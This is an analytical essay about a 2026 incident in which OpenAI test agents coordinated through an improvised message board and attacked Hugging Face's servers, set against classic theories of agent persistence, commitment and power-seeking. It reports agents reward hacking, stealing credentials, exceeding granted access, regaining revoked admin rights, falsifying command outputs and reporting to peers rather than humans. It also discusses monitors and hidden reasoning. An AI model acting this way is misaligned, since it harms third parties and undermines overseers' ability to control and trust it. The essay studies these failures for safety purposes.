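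On 8 July one agent concluded that its task was impossible and left a request for ideas where other agents could see it. Others replied, and the exchange grew into a message board. METR, which evaluates AI models, and the safety group Redwood Research found that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files on the board by 13 July (METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). About 700 of those agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

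According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July and announced the intrusion on 16 July, without knowing which model was behind it. OpenAI did not connect the intrusion to its own agents until 20 July.

The attack could not have improved any agent's score. Within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But they had read the paper describing the test, and believed an automated scorer would also check whether they had used the intended flaw. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so they could have submitted their flags on the first day and passed.

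*Deviant Machines* (2026) compares three accounts of the agents' motive. Hugging Face inferred that the agents wanted the test's solutions, METR concluded that they mostly wanted to learn how to trick the scorer, and OpenAI stressed the agents' mistaken belief about what the scorer checked. The last two accounts are compatible, and the first is roughly right. In METR's sample of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 expressed interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of other runs.

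These findings come from three investigators who spent six days at OpenAI, which confined their work almost entirely to the week of 7 to 13 July and could redact non-public information from their report. They could not run the main model themselves. They had far too much text to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that accounted for about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack. METR warns that Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. The number of agents on the board is more reliable than the findings about motives, because it rests largely on a simple text search, while the findings about motives depend on Sol's judgement.

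### Impossible tasks and persistent agents

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) names four patterns that contributed to the incident: reward hacking (earning a good score in a way the test's designers did not intend), persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and the agents' tendency to adopt one another's goals.

The most striking evidence concerns persistence. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. These made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. On average, an unsolved task therefore came up about 47 times as often as one of the others. Agents that could do more reasoning were also more likely to use the board. This may be partly because an agent still working on the third day had had longer to find the board than one that finished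 on the first.

Training also contributed to the behaviour. OpenAI had trained the main model, a research model it never meant to release, for persistence and collaboration with other agents. During training, some agents earned rewards after probing systems outside their task, which reinforced the probing. Serious forms of unauthorised communication, such as passing data to other agents, became more common over one of the training runs that contributed to the model.

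These findings support the view that danger comes from agents pursuing goals capably. Carlsmith's condition suggests why impossible tasks mattered so much. Suppose extra access is worth 10 to an agent, and its aversion to what it must do to get it and its aversion to failing are both 1. If honest work on a solvable task is worth 5, the agent has reason to seek the access only when its chance of success is above 60 per cent. If the task is impossible, honest work is worth nothing, and the threshold falls to 10 per cent.

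But the agents' goal, passing a test, was short-term, and their runs lasted days at most. A proposal that singles out long-term planning agents, like Cohen and colleagues', might not have covered them.

The agents' goals were not especially stable either, and although the group was persistent, it did not act as a single coherent planner. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems because its instructions did not cover them. Another agent then posted a message telling it to go ahead within six minutes, and the first agent treated this as authorisation. OpenAI also found agents blocking one another's work and ignoring requests to pause.

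### The agents' scores on both lists

The table separates what OpenAI set up from what the agents on the board did.

| Property | As OpenAI designed the test | As the agents behaved |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Yes | Yes |
| Social ability | No | Yes |
| Reactivity | Yes | Yes |
| Pro-activeness | Yes | Yes |
| Goal persistence | Yes | Yes |
| Independent consequential action | No, because the test should have contained the effects | Yes |
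| Resource acquisition | No | Yes |
| Resistance to interruption | No | Disputed |

An inspector who scored the design in advance would have found three of the four classic criteria and one of the four risk-relevant properties. These systems would have qualified as agents under the classic criteria, but so would the tens of thousands of agents that never used the board.

The autonomy view has the same problem. Nobody approved the agents' actions one by one, and a competent reviewer would surely have stopped the attack, so the incident is a good example of what Mitchell and colleagues feared. But every agent in the test had this autonomy, and only a small minority attacked anyone. Autonomy helps explain why nothing stopped the attackers, but not why they attacked when most agents didn't.

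Human oversight also failed when staff had a chance to intervene. On 27 June, during an earlier run of the test, a security alert led OpenAI's staff to agents using an improvised message board. The staff on call advised that the run did not need to stop. In the earlier model of expected harm, c is the chance of catching the mistake in time, and it was still low here even though a person was available.

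For the view that defines agency by effects, the main lesson is that a system's grade depends on where its boundary is drawn. OpenAI intended the test to be a simulation whose results it could discard, but the agents could reach another company's servers. A grade based on the intended environment would have been badly wrong, and finding out what the agents could reach would have required someone to test the isolation against agents this capable.

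The agents also adapted to the expected effects of their actions, as the causal test requires, but some of those effects were imaginary. OpenAI's version had in effect removed the scorer's check on methods. This did not change the agents' behavior, but the test does not count that against them because they never learned of the removal.

### Social ability that nobody had granted

OpenAI trains its models to work together through a collaboration tool. It meant to keep the agents in this test isolated from one another, but they communicated anyway. They easily met the 1995 criterion and came close to meeting La Malfa and colleagues' stricter standard, which includes negotiation. Agents divided up the work, objected to one another's plans and occasionally traded favours. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began signing their messages cryptographically.

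One agent became a major coordinator. It had the same task as the agent that founded the main board, but a much larger budget, so the founder sent it a file of notes and let it take over the research. While it was active, it sent roughly a tenth of all the assignments on the board. Of 30 agents that METR sampled at random, 9 had at some point received work that traced back to this coordinator.

Contact with the group seems to have mattered a great deal. METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, and more than 90 per cent of them joined the attack. METR believes the group reached milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability would probably not have reached alone. But it adds that the agents never found a general way to fool the scorer, which was their main aim, and that some of the coordination may have been a distraction.

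*OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026), a reproduction of the incident, concludes that a test of one agent in one run would miss some of the danger. Some of the steps, such as leaving a file in a shared place or asking for help, were not very serious in themselves but became serious when thousands of runs built on one another. It may take very little to start agents coordinating. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026), one line of configuration that listed a shared message board was enough, although none of the 233 agents that held a key opened the board, so none passed one on.

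None of the four views treats social ability as central. The goal-pursuit view comes closest because Carlsmith considers persuasion, but most of these agents needed little persuading. The finding fits the fourth view in one respect, since the agents saw traces of one another through a shared service, which was part of their surroundings rather than part of any single agent.

### Agents that worked for the group

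The agents gathered passwords, server access and a route to the internet, all beyond what they had been granted for the test. In METR's sample of 100, 66 showed a broader interest in shared infrastructure or credentials, and 21 mentioned helping other agents or strengthening the group. OpenAI found that some agents had stopped reasoning about their own tasks and were pursuing whatever access might be useful to the group.

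The goal-pursuit view largely predicts this resource acquisition, except that some of these agents gathered resources for other agents' goals. Someone who examined only an agent's assigned task could therefore have underestimated what it would try to obtain.

Some agents went further and gave up their own runs. The group wanted to know what happened after an agent submitted its answer, but an agent's run ended at that point. So coordinators recruited volunteers, usually agents with little budget left, for experiments that might crash their runs or make them fail their tasks. One volunteer had to accept "permadeath" first. Another still had a very large budget and worried about wasting its chance. It agreed after others pressed it, reasoning that its prospects were already close to zero. METR saw several runs end this way. But the agent that had first proposed such an experiment removed its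 own version minutes before submitting, because it judged the risk to its task too high.

These cases count against the simple prediction that agents will try to keep themselves running. They are compatible with the more careful argument that a system favours continuing only when V(continue) is greater than V(stop). An agent that expects to fail anyway, and gives some weight to the group's success, can value stopping more highly. This is not very reassuring for safety, because an agent that doesn't mind ending its run may take risks that a more cautious one would avoid.

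A few agents refused to take part. METR found one that recognised the attack as malicious and stayed out of it entirely, and OpenAI quotes others that "walked away". Some agents refused only particular actions. When one asked the board whether it could email a researcher to request access to some data, another vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating a person to get access), although it had itself found the leaked Hugging Face passwords. Many others recognised that the attack was outside their task and carried on. One justified this by saying that the task was impossible and that its peers were doing the same.

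A search of about 1,300 transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did so. According to the AI that analysed these cases, the agents saw reporting as outside their task, saw no easy way to do it, or reported the problem to the message board instead. They did not look for a way to reach a person. This gives some support to the autonomy view, because a test that included a person would at least have given the agents someone to tell.

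### Whether the agents resisted being stopped

Agents had been using an earlier message board since May. Their heavy traffic caused an outage on 4 July, and OpenAI then removed their stolen access and rebuilt the service they had been using, which wiped the board. Agents built a new board within about a day of the test restarting.

The agents' behavior fits a literal reading of resistance to interruption, since they undid part of the repair almost immediately. But OpenAI had cleared the board only as a side effect, and the leaders in charge of the response did not yet realize that the board existed. Nobody had told the agents to stop communicating. The agent that founded the main new board was looking for help with its task and did not know that others had started a smaller board five hours earlier.

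A better explanation is that OpenAI had repaired the service but not the model. The agents that rebuilt the board ran on a model trained while the old board was in use. They faced the same kind of impossible task and did what similar agents had done before. This is evidence of goal persistence and a learned habit, but only weak evidence of resistance to being stopped.

The later struggle over access is a stronger case. On 5 July OpenAI had deliberately revoked the agents' administrator rights over the service. Agents regained those rights on 13 July, and on 19 July agents running a different model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to do so again. The agents' behaviour made OpenAI's correction harder to maintain. Since the definition leaves out motive, it arguably covers this, although neither report shows that the agents were trying to avoid a shutdown.

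Other episodes suggest the opposite. Early on 12 July, a large share of the runs ended at the same moment, including those of every major attack coordinator METR identified. METR thinks some outside process killed them. It reports no attempt by the agents to prevent this, but it did not examine the final moments of those runs. When Hugging Face cut off access the next day, some of the remaining agents simply reported the loss or waited for the service to return.

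Many agents also tried to falsify the records of their own actions. METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent of the total, in which an agent had made a command appear to produce a false result. These were small tests, and the agents' stated aim was to fool the automated scorer, not people. OpenAI reports that no such attempt affected the logs that its graders and monitors see, which is hard to reconcile with METR's finding. Whatever the agents' aim, falsified records could make it harder for people to notice that an agent needs stopping.

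### What better safeguards might have changed

The fourth view attributes the incident to OpenAI's inadequate precautions. In AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*, Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, argues that basic engineering practices could have prevented it. She regards talk of the models' autonomy or intent as a convenient way for OpenAI to avoid responsibility.

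OpenAI's own evidence supports much of her criticism. The company had switched off safeguards that its public products have, partly to measure the models' full abilities. Its system for monitoring models' written reasoning did not cover this test. OpenAI estimates that the system's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. In a test OpenAI designed afterwards, the software and instructions from its public products could reduce the models' tendency to attack outside infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

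That last result matters because it concerns the models' surroundings, which the classic criteria don't cover. A model in a loop with tools would be autonomous, reactive and pro-active with or without those instructions. However, the figures come from OpenAI alone. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, notes that the independent investigation did not cover how well the safeguards worked. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, adds that OpenAI's report left out the exact prompt it gave the agents. METR does say that the instructions clearly permitted using only the intended flaw.

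Khlaaf goes too far if she means that the agents had no autonomy even in the 1995 sense, since they acted for days without direct human intervention. Weak precautions also can't explain why agents with unsolved tasks and large budgets were so much more likely to use the board than others in the same test. Comparing the two models would help separate the effects of training and surroundings, but the published figures don't allow it. About 5 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, and neither report gives the number of Sol agents that OpenAI started.

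## Whether pro-activeness covers persistence in the face of obstacles

In July 2026, the agents on the message board kept working on tasks that no OpenAI model had solved. Pro-activeness is the classic criterion closest to this behaviour, but it concerns taking the initiative, which is how goal-directed action starts. Wooldridge and Jennings do not specify what an agent must do after an action fails.

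Pro-activeness and persistence are separate properties, as two hypothetical backup programs show. The first detects that nobody has backed up a computer for a week and starts a backup unasked, but quits at the first error message, so it is pro-active but not persistent. The second starts only when a technician types a command. If the disk is full, it compresses old files, then looks for a second disk, and finally tries to log in to a colleague's online storage. This program is persistent but not pro-active, and a safety researcher would worry about it rather than the first.

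The program that quits at the first error is pro-active. The 1995 wording can fairly be read to cover the second program too, since it tried the colleague's account without being told to, and on that reading any program that looks for new routes is pro-active. An inspector who knows that a system meets the criterion therefore still can't tell whether it will give up.

### Persistent goals

Researchers studied persistence in the 1990s, but under the strong notion of agency, which describes systems by their beliefs, goals and intentions. They drew on the philosopher Michael Bratman, who argued that an intention settles what a person will do in a way that a desire doesn't. Someone who would like to play basketball this afternoon still weighs that against other wishes, while someone who intends to play normally just goes. Following Bratman, Wooldridge and Jennings list seven properties that a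 theory of intention should capture, including that agents track whether their attempts succeed and tend to try again if they fail.

Engineers wanted persistence because it makes an agent reliable. *Practical Reasoning Agents*, a set of lecture slides for a textbook on multi-agent systems, illustrates this with a story about a household robot called Willie. Its owner asks for a beer, and twenty minutes later Willie explains that it intended to bring one but decided to do something else. The manufacturer makes Willie more committed. The next time the owner asks for a beer and then says "never mind", Willie brings it anyway. After another repair, Willie fetches the last bottle, smashes it on purpose and leaves. Its specification allowed it to drop a commitment that had become impossible, and smashing the bottle made this one impossible.

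Nobody can delegate a job to a robot that may wander off, so some persistence is necessary. But the unwanted beer shows that persistence needs limits, which are easy to get wrong, as happened with the smashed bottle.

Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention is Choice with Commitment*, set such limits by specifying when an agent can drop a goal. Their central concept is the persistent goal. Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990), in *On Acting Together*, give a slightly revised definition. An agent has a persistent goal p, held for a reason q, if:

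- it believes that p is not yet true;
- it wants p to become true at some point; and
- it goes on wanting this until it believes that p is true, that p will never be true, or that q is false.

The reason q covers the case of the unwanted beer. If Willie is fetching a beer because the owner wants one, the goal ends when the owner says "never mind." The robot that smashed the bottle followed the rule about when to drop a goal, but it broke the more basic requirement that it want the beer to arrive.

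An agent can keep a goal without working towards it. *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation* (Creel, 2005) summarises a criticism that the computer scientist Munindar Singh made of a theorem in Cohen and Levesque's theory. According to the theorem, an agent's persistent goals eventually come true under certain conditions. Singh objected that this would hold even if the agent never tried to achieve them. The definition of a persistent goal therefore covers keeping a goal but omits the other half of what safety researchers mean by goal persistence, which is Bratman's point about trying again, by a new route if necessary.

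*Practical Reasoning Agents* shows how to program that half. The agent chooses an intention, makes a plan for it, carries out the first action and observes the result. It then checks whether the rest of the plan still makes sense, and if not, makes a new plan for the same intention. Many programs of the period fell short of the theory because they stored a goal as a procedure to run, with no description of the intended result. These programs couldn't check whether that result already existed or had become impossible.

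Much of a language-model agent's persistence comes from the loop it runs in. When an action fails, the error message is added to the model's next input, and the model can try again. A developer who wants the agent to stop at an error has to build that in separately, through training, instructions or a rule in the surrounding program.

### Three kinds of commitment and a missing permission

Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, define three policies for keeping an intention (BDI stands for belief, desire and intention). Under *blind commitment*, an agent keeps an intention until it believes it has achieved it. Under *single-minded commitment*, it also drops the intention once it no longer believes that success is possible. Under *open-minded commitment*, it keeps the intention only while the result is still one of its goals. If BEL stands for what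 the agent believes, GOAL for what it has as a goal, and "possible p" means that at least one course of events open to it leads to p, the agent keeps its intention until:

- blind: BEL(p)
- single-minded: BEL(p), or not BEL(possible p)
- open-minded: BEL(p), or not GOAL(possible p)

Rao and Georgeff's other axioms allow an agent to intend only what it believes possible, so a blindly committed agent must keep believing that success is possible for as long as it keeps the intention. The axioms also rule out intentions that last for ever. Since the agent cannot accept defeat but must eventually stop, it will inevitably come to believe that it has succeeded. Rao and Georgeff can guarantee that it actually succeeds only by adding the assumption that its beliefs are true. Without that assumption, the agent may end with a false belief that the job is done.

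Suppose a manager asks a language-model agent for a monthly sales report. The database returns "permission denied", but the agent has seen a configuration file containing a colleague's password. The table compares this case with one where the agent believes there is no way to get the figures and one where the manager cancels the report.

| Commitment | Permission denied, but the password would work | No route to the figures | Manager cancels the report |
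|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | Continues | Continues | Continues |
| Single-minded | Continues | Stops | Continues |
| Open-minded | Continues | Stops | Stops, if the agent then drops the goal |

The open-minded agent stops when there is no route to its goal because, under the axioms, it can't have a goal that it believes impossible. All three agents continue in the case that matters most for safety, because the report is unfinished, the manager still wants it, and the password could be used to produce it. Continuing only means keeping the intention, so an agent might ask the manager for access instead of using the password, but none of the three policies gives it a reason to prefer asking.

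Rao and Georgeff also separate commitment to ends, such as having the report, from commitment to means, such as querying the database. They find it particularly interesting to combine open-mindedness about ends with single-mindedness about means. Such an agent can change its goal but won't reconsider its chosen way of reaching it. A safer agent would do roughly the reverse, sticking to the job but readily giving up a particular way of doing it.

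Impossibility also limits persistence less as agents become more capable. An agent that can only send database queries will soon conclude that the sales figures are out of reach, while one that can search for passwords and exploit security flaws will rarely conclude that anything is. The agent whose request for ideas led to the message board thought its task was impossible, but only the intended method was unavailable, and a passing score still seemed achievable by other means.

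### When persistence pays

Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, tested how committed an agent should be to its intentions. They used a simplified version of Tileworld, a simulated grid in which holes appear and vanish and an agent scores points by reaching them in time. They varied how quickly the world changed and compared the performance of "bold" agents, which never reconsidered their intentions while carrying out a plan, and "cautious" agents, which reconsidered after every action.

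When the world changed slowly, bold agents did better, because cautious ones wasted time reconsidering their intentions. When it changed quickly, cautious agents tended to do better, because they noticed when an intention was bound to fail and could take advantage of new opportunities.

Suppose, for example, that a hole is ten steps away, each step takes one second, and each pause to reconsider takes two. If the hole stays put, the bold agent arrives after 10 seconds and the cautious one after about 30. If the hole vanishes during the first step, the cautious agent finds out after 3 seconds and can head for another hole, while the bold agent keeps walking for the full 10.

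These experiments treat persistence purely as a question of efficiency. The worst that a bold agent in Tileworld can do is waste its own time, whereas an agent with a colleague's password can harm other people. *Practical Reasoning Agents* suggests adding a component that decides when the agent should reconsider, and a simple rule for that component shows how much difference this makes. Let r be the probability that reconsidering would change the plan, L the loss that the change would avoid, and c the cost of reconsidering. The agent should stop and think when

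r × L > c.

If r is 1 per cent and c is 1, a loss of 10 gives 0.1, so the agent should carry on, while a loss of 1,000 gives 10, so it should stop. If a designer counted only the agent's wasted time in L, the agent would persist too readily whenever its mistakes harmed other people.

### What current models do when a task is blocked

After the July incident, OpenAI built a test based on it that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and measures whether the model exceeds the limits set for it. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident, did so in 48 per cent of cases when it ran without the safeguards used in public products. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, never exceeded its limits in the test.

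The result for Sol suggests that, without safeguards, a blocked task is often enough to make a persistent model overstep its limits. The result for Astra suggests that a model can be good at solving problems without doing this. Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which tests how models handle unfamiliar problems, called Astra a significant advance in navigating new environments and looking for solutions there.

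A failure rate of zero is more reassuring when the test has more runs. If the true rate were 1 per cent, a test of 300 runs would still show no failures about 5 per cent of the time. With that 1 per cent failure rate, agents would overstep about 300 times in 30,000 runs.

The improvement is smaller on more ordinary work. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. These flags cover more than blocked tasks, so they don't contradict the earlier zero, but they show that it isn't a general rate of misbehaviour. In simulated browsing and office work, Astra was significantly less likely than Sol to take actions such as making unauthorised transactions or getting around controls.

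A model could also score zero by giving up at the first error, which would make it safe in this respect but not very useful. A test could distinguish restraint from giving up by using several versions of the same task.

| Version of the task | Agent that gives up at once | Agent that persists within its limits | Agent that persists by any means |
|---|---|---|---|
| A permitted detour exists | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
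| Only a forbidden detour exists | Stops | Stops | Oversteps |
| No detour exists | Stops | Stops | Keeps looking |

Testers need the version with a permitted detour to see whether an agent persists at all, and the version with only a forbidden detour to see whether it respects its limits. In the sales example, asking the manager for access would be a permitted detour.

An agent that stops should also tell someone why. Levesque and colleagues explain this duty with an example in which one driver leads another home. Suppose the leader realises that he doesn't know where the other man lives, so his goal of leading him there is impossible. Under the definition of an individual persistent goal, he could then drop the goal and speed away. Levesque and colleagues argue that drivers who are truly acting together have a joint commitment, so when one of them privately discovers that the goal is impossible,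 he acquires a new persistent goal to make sure that they both know it.

By this standard, an agent that silently abandons the sales report has failed the manager, even if it respected every limit. The agents in the July incident did worse. Those that reported problems to the message board instead of a human treated the other agents as the team that needed to know.

Even under joint commitment, an agent has to report only when the goal is achieved or becomes impossible, or when the reason for it no longer applies. An agent that used its colleague's password to get the figures would only have to report that the work is finished. People might learn about the password by reading the agent's written reasoning, but this is becoming less reliable. OpenAI found that Astra controls its reasoning text better than Sol does and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. That makes it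 more important to train agents to report obstacles, and to check their reports against a record of their actions.

### Persistence without authorisation

Persistence is mostly harmless when every method an agent may try is acceptable. A backup program that tries four approved disks and then asks for help is reliable. Most of the danger comes from the means an agent uses, as with Weld and Etzioni's file-deleting softbot.

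Even so, persistence adds some risk of its own. Suppose each new route has a 1 per cent chance of causing harm that the agent doesn't foresee, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of n routes causes harm is

1 − 0.99ⁿ,

which is about 10 per cent for ten routes and 63 per cent for a hundred. The real figures could be worse, because an agent will usually try the obvious, approved routes first, so the later ones are more likely to be unsuitable. Repetition can do damage as well. Ten thousand login attempts may lock a colleague out of an account even if each attempt is permitted. A sensible design therefore limits the number of attempts as well as the kinds of action.

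The classic theories let an agent stop when it believes that the goal is achieved, that it is impossible, or that the reason for it has gone. None of these conditions applies to the agent with its colleague's password, because the obstacle is a lack of authorisation. A designer could replace "p will never be true" in the definition of a persistent goal with "no authorised course of action will make p true". If nothing can make p true, no authorised action can, so the agent would still stop in every case where the original definition stops it, and also when only unauthorised routes remained.

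Cohen and Levesque's theory can express the missing condition, but it doesn't require an agent to have it. The reason q can be anything, including the manager's permission. Making the goal of writing the report depend on that permission works if the manager withdraws it for the whole report. In the example, however, the manager has authorised the report, but nobody has authorised the use of the password. Levesque and colleagues let an agent hold each subgoal for its own reason, so a designer could make the subgoal "log in with this password" depend on permission to use it.

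The condition is hard to apply. "Permission denied" may mean that the agent saved its own file with the wrong settings, which it should fix, or that someone decided to keep the sales figures private, which it should respect. An agent that stopped at every such message would be nearly useless for programming. Sometimes no message appears, because a system accepts a stolen password the same way it accepts a legitimate one.

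The stopping conditions in these theories also depend on what the agent believes, and an agent can easily be wrong about authorisation. During the attack on Hugging Face, one agent took another agent's message as authorisation, and a condition that referred only to beliefs would not have stopped it. An agent also needs to know who is entitled to give permission, and the safeguard is much stronger if the database independently checks this and refuses the borrowed password.

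## Whether resource acquisition follows from the classic criteria

An agent that logs in with a colleague's password is acquiring resources as well as persisting, because it gains access that nobody granted. None of the 1990s definitions described above lists resource acquisition, but it might follow from their criteria if any system that pursues goals on its own initiative tends to gather the means to reach them.

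### Limits set by the platform

Programmers in the 1990s usually wrote out the complete list of actions an agent could take. An agent could acquire something only if its programmer had included an action for acquiring it, so there was little reason to include resource acquisition in a definition. Engineers did worry about how much agents would consume, but they relied on the platform the agents ran on to control this.

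Telescript, a programming language from General Magic, is a good example. Its programs were mobile agents, which move from one computer to another while running. *Mobile Agent White Paper* (White, 1996) describes one that travels to a ticket seller's computer to buy theatre seats, then to a florist's to order roses for the same evening.

Each agent had a permit, which listed the instructions it could carry out and limited its lifetime, size and amount of computation. The agent could read its permit but not extend it. The system blocked forbidden instructions and destroyed any agent that exceeded a limit. An agent with permission to create other agents had to share its allowance with them, so if an agent with 1,000 units of computation made nine copies of itself, the ten would have 1,000 units in total. *Info on Telescript*, a note on the language, calls secure permits crucial for stopping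 agents from cloning themselves until the computer crashes.

The agent's owner, the place it was visiting and the operator of that part of the network could each issue a permit, and the agent could do only what all three allowed. If the three permits allowed 60, 10 and 30 minutes, the agent had 10. Agents also could not hide or falsify whom they represented, so they could not do the equivalent of borrowing a colleague's password.

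One of White's sample programs is a shopping agent that waits at a warehouse for a price to fall. It uses at most 90 per cent of its time and computation and reserves the rest for the journey home. But White wrote that precaution into the program, and it makes the agent save resources rather than seek more.

White wanted permits as a defence against "ill-programmed or ill-intentioned agents", which typically ran on servers where no user was watching. In their patent, White, Helgeson and Steedman likewise sought to prevent unauthorised or accidental overuse of the network. They therefore foresaw agents that used too many resources, but they had less reason to plan for an agent that invents its own way around a permit, since a Telescript agent followed the procedure its programmer had written.

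### Why most goals favour more resources

The usual argument that agents will seek resources starts from goals, not from any definition of an agent. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have "drives", meaning "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". In a 2008 conference talk, *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), he gave the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. More space, time, energy and matter would help it play, as they would help with almost any goal, and its goal gives it no reason to avoid hurting others to get them. Omohundro concluded that without very careful design the robot would break into other machines and steal resources.

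Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, called the general idea the *instrumental convergence thesis*. It holds that some instrumental goals would make an agent more likely to achieve its final goal, across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He lists five: acquiring resources, preserving oneself, keeping one's final goals unchanged, improving one's own thinking, and developing better technology. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) suggests that many, perhaps all, of the proposed convergent goals are ways of seeking power.

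An agent with a modest goal may still have an incentive to acquire resources. Bostrom imagines an agent whose goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use extra resources to check repeatedly that there really are 32. Each check is worth less than the one before, but the agent has a reason to continue as long as checking has no downside and no other action would serve its goal better.

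Bostrom himself makes the important qualification that acquiring resources takes effort. He expects unlimited acquisition from a superintelligence that has advanced technology and no rivals. An agent without an easy way to get resources, or with equally powerful competitors, may often find that more resources are not worth the effort.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) put the argument in mathematical form in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. In their model, an agent moves among a finite number of states, and a reward function gives each state a value. An optimal policy earns as much reward as possible over time, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1. They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals and measure it, roughly, by how much reward an agent could earn from a given state, averaged over many reward functions.

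A small example shows why optimal policies tend to keep options open. Suppose a traveller can take a bus, which goes only to town A, or a train, which stops at towns B, C and D. If the four towns get independent random values from the same continuous distribution, each is equally likely to be the best. The best town is therefore on the train line with probability 3/4. If the train served k towns, the probability would be

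k ÷ (k + 1).

Turner and colleagues do not need to assume that the values are random. Any four different values, such as 10, 6, 3 and 1, can be assigned to the four towns in 24 ways. The 10 goes to town A in 6 of them and to a town on the train line in the other 18, so the train is optimal in most of the assignments.

Their general result guarantees only that at least half of the assignments favour the choice with more options. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) raises this to at least three quarters in one of their examples, where the alternative is a state the agent can never leave. It adds that in the video game Pac-Man, perhaps only one reward function in a million would make dying immediately the best choice.

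The theorem assumes that the agent chooses optimally and knows which state it is in. It also assumes that the larger set of options contains a copy of the smaller one, as the train line does here, since any one of its towns could stand in for A. When Turner and colleagues say "most" reward functions, they count every reassignment of the values equally, although some may be much more likely than others in practice.

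The agent must also look ahead. If only the next reward counts (γ = 0), a traveller compares the bus ride with the train ride and ignores where they lead. If the values of the two rides are random, the traveller is equally likely to prefer either.

Nor is the theorem directly about resources. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal policies tend to accumulate them at the expense of other agents. Money and computing power do usually give an agent more options, but getting them has a cost. Suppose the towns' values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the train costs c more than the bus. The probability that the train is still the better choice is

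3/4 − c + c⁴/4.

A cost of 0.25 reduces it from 75 per cent to about 50 per cent, and a cost of 0.5 to about 27 per cent. A moderate cost can therefore remove the tendency even in a model that favours keeping options open.

### From the four criteria to seeking resources

Omohundro had in mind a system that takes the actions most likely to achieve its goal. The 1995 criteria require much less. To conclude from them that a system will seek resources, we must also assume that it compares different ways of reaching its goal, that it plans far enough ahead to benefit from resources it acquires now, that more resources would help it reach its goal, and that it has some way of getting them.

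Sumpy is a program from the 1990s that compresses and backs up files. Suppose it also exchanged messages with copies of itself on other computers, so that they didn't back up the same file twice. It would then meet all four classic criteria, because it runs unsupervised, communicates, goes to sleep when the computer is busy, and looks for files to compress without being asked. The table compares this program with versions that a developer might build.

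| What the inference needs | The compressing program | A version that has it |
|---|---|---|
| Planning over means | Compresses any file that nobody has opened for 30 days | Searches for any series of commands that would free space |
| A long enough horizon | Deals with one file at a time | Tries to keep enough space free for the next year |
| A goal that more resources would serve | Has finished once it has compressed every old file | Tries to store as many backups as possible |
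| Available ways to get resources | Can only compress and copy files | Can rent storage with the company's credit card |

The original program meets the four criteria even though it lacks everything in the left-hand column. Pro-activeness comes closest to requiring something in that column, because it requires a goal, but the goal can be one that extra resources would not help achieve. So a system that is an agent in the weak sense will not necessarily acquire resources.

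The case for expecting resource acquisition is much stronger for a system that has all the features in the right-hand column, though acquisition is still not certain. The program might delete duplicate files instead if that is cheaper than renting storage. Its developers might also have trained it to ask before spending money, in which case renting storage with their approval would not count as resource acquisition.

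Systems can also acquire resources without reasoning that those resources would be useful. The Morris worm took over thousands of computers because its creator had programmed it to spread. Training might have a similar effect, since an agent rewarded for probing systems outside its task may keep doing so even when it gains nothing. An inspector who looked only for long-range planners would miss both cases.

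### The objections of Gallow and Thorstad

Two philosophers doubt that even a very capable planner would generally seek resources. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia. He represents her unknown desires by assigning a random number to each way the world could turn out, and assumes that she chooses the action with the highest expected value. In a one-off decision, she is then equally likely to prefer either of any two actions, so she is as likely to prefer not gathering resources as gathering them.

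Gallow finds three biases in Sia's choices. She tends to leave less to chance, to preserve her desires, and to choose actions that allow more choices later. None of these is a bias towards resources, and the last does not even make her favour survival. Suppose Sia can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same decision again if she survives. Playing can lead to many more choices, so under Gallow's assumptions she is more likely to play, despite a one-in-six chance of death.

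He also points out that something can be useful to have but not worth pursuing. Being a billionaire might help him achieve his aims, but he is unlikely to try to become one, because trying would take time and could fail. For some goals, gathering resources is clearly counterproductive. If Sia's only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to gather resources would delay the delivery.

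The main weakness of Gallow's model is its assumption about desires. It treats Sia finishing a sales report with a stolen password and Sia finishing it honestly as different outcomes with unrelated values, so she might dislike the theft as much as she likes the report. But developers often reward agents for results, and an agent trained that way may value the two outcomes about equally. It would then have a reason to steal the password simply because doing so would help it finish the report. In an online discussion of a draft, Gallow identified his way of assigning probabilities to desires as the place where a critic could object.

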